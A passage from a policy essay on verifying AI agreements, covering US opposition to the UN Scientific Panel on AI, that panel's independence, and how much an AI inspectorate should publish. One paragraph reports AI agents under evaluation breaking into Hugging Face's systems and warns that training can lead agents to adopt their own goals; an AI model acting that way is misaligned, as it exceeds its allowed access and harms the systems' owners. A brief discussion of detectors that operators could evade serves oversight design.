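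The American adviser on the first Safety Report worked for the Commerce Department. The United States commented on drafts of the second edition but did not put its name to it. It is unclear whether the US objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international projects in general. The report was published anyway. The writers had full discretion over the text, and the panel nominated by governments gave only technical feedback. But staff from Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat, so the report still depended on one government's support.

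The UN's AI panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to non-military matters and to analysing existing research. The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, but six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the candidates the Secretary-General had recommended. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

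The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, Newsday reported. The United States was objecting to the panel itself, since it had not yet published anything. China supported the appointments but urged the panel to make capacity-building (help for countries with less AI expertise) a "core issue". This was much milder pressure, though a panel that spent most of its time on capacity-building would have less time to examine the risks of Chinese or American models. Ukraine abstained because it believed that the Russian member's links to state institutions created a conflict of interest.

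In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for developing countries recalls that his group wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any such role. The resolution left the panel's working rules undefined. Although almost every government wanted to protect the panel from industry, four of its members work mainly for large American technology firms.

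At the February vote, Britain asked the UN Scientific Panel on AI to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement. In its first report, in July, the panel stated only that the report represented a "broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised the report for smoothing over disagreements and omitting members' financial interests. It also noted that the report relied heavily on evidence from AI developers while warning about developers who assess themselves. The paper did not claim that anyone had captured the panel. But an inspectorate that took its evidence mainly from operators' logs would be open to the same criticism, and the accused state's rivals would make it far more forcefully.

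Both assessments differ from an inspectorate in their powers over states. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that the UN panel is not a regulator and will not enforce standards. It has no right to enter a data centre and no agreement against which to judge anyone. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence.

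The panel came closest to an inspectorate's work in September 2026, when it examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and raised the more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own (United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). It released the brief unedited while world leaders were meeting in New York. Speed made sense for a warning about a known incident, but an inspectorate accusing a state of a secret violation would need to finish its checks first, because one careless error could discredit the rest of the report.

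The American vote against the panel is a bad sign for an inspectorate, since a government that opposes a panel of scientists reading published research may well object more strongly to foreign inspectors in its data centres. But the panel could tell the United States little new about China, while an inspectorate with access to Chinese data centres could tell it much more, so the vote does not rule out American support for an inspectorate.

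### How much to publish

Publicity helped to protect the inspectors' findings on Iraq, where anyone could check the name of a foreign minister in the Niger documents. But few people could check an AI inspectorate's estimate of computing operations, and publishing everything they would need might reveal how a company built its model. Even electrical recordings can be sensitive. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites earlier research showing that magnetic signals from a chip's power cables can reveal the structure of an AI model.

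Publishing the exact detection method could also help states to cheat. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector, so his results may be too optimistic once operators know its settings. This risk conflicts with the case for fixing methods openly in advance. The inspectorate could resolve much of the conflict by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the method before collecting any data. The fingerprint would not disclose the settings, but reviewers with access to them could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed them.

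The public report could then contain the estimate, its margin of error, each laboratory's conclusion, any dissent and the accused state's reply. All member states would receive a technical annex with the company's secrets removed. The original recordings, and any code or weights, would stay in a facility that both AI powers helped guard. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that rival states could secure together, where approved analysts could repeat the work and take away only the results.

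An accused government would be tempted to call anything embarrassing a trade secret. The small independent panel suggested earlier for removing confidential details from dissents could also rule on these claims, within the review period. It could remove details of how a model works, but never the estimate or the fact that an operator had refused access.

Under this arrangement, most countries would have to trust laboratories whose work they could not repeat. Agreement between laboratories in rival countries would give them some reassurance, though less than seeing the evidence would. But AI companies' secrets lose value quickly, because newer models overtake old ones. The inspectorate could therefore release most of the withheld technical evidence after perhaps three years, keeping back only what would still help someone evade detection or build a dangerous model.
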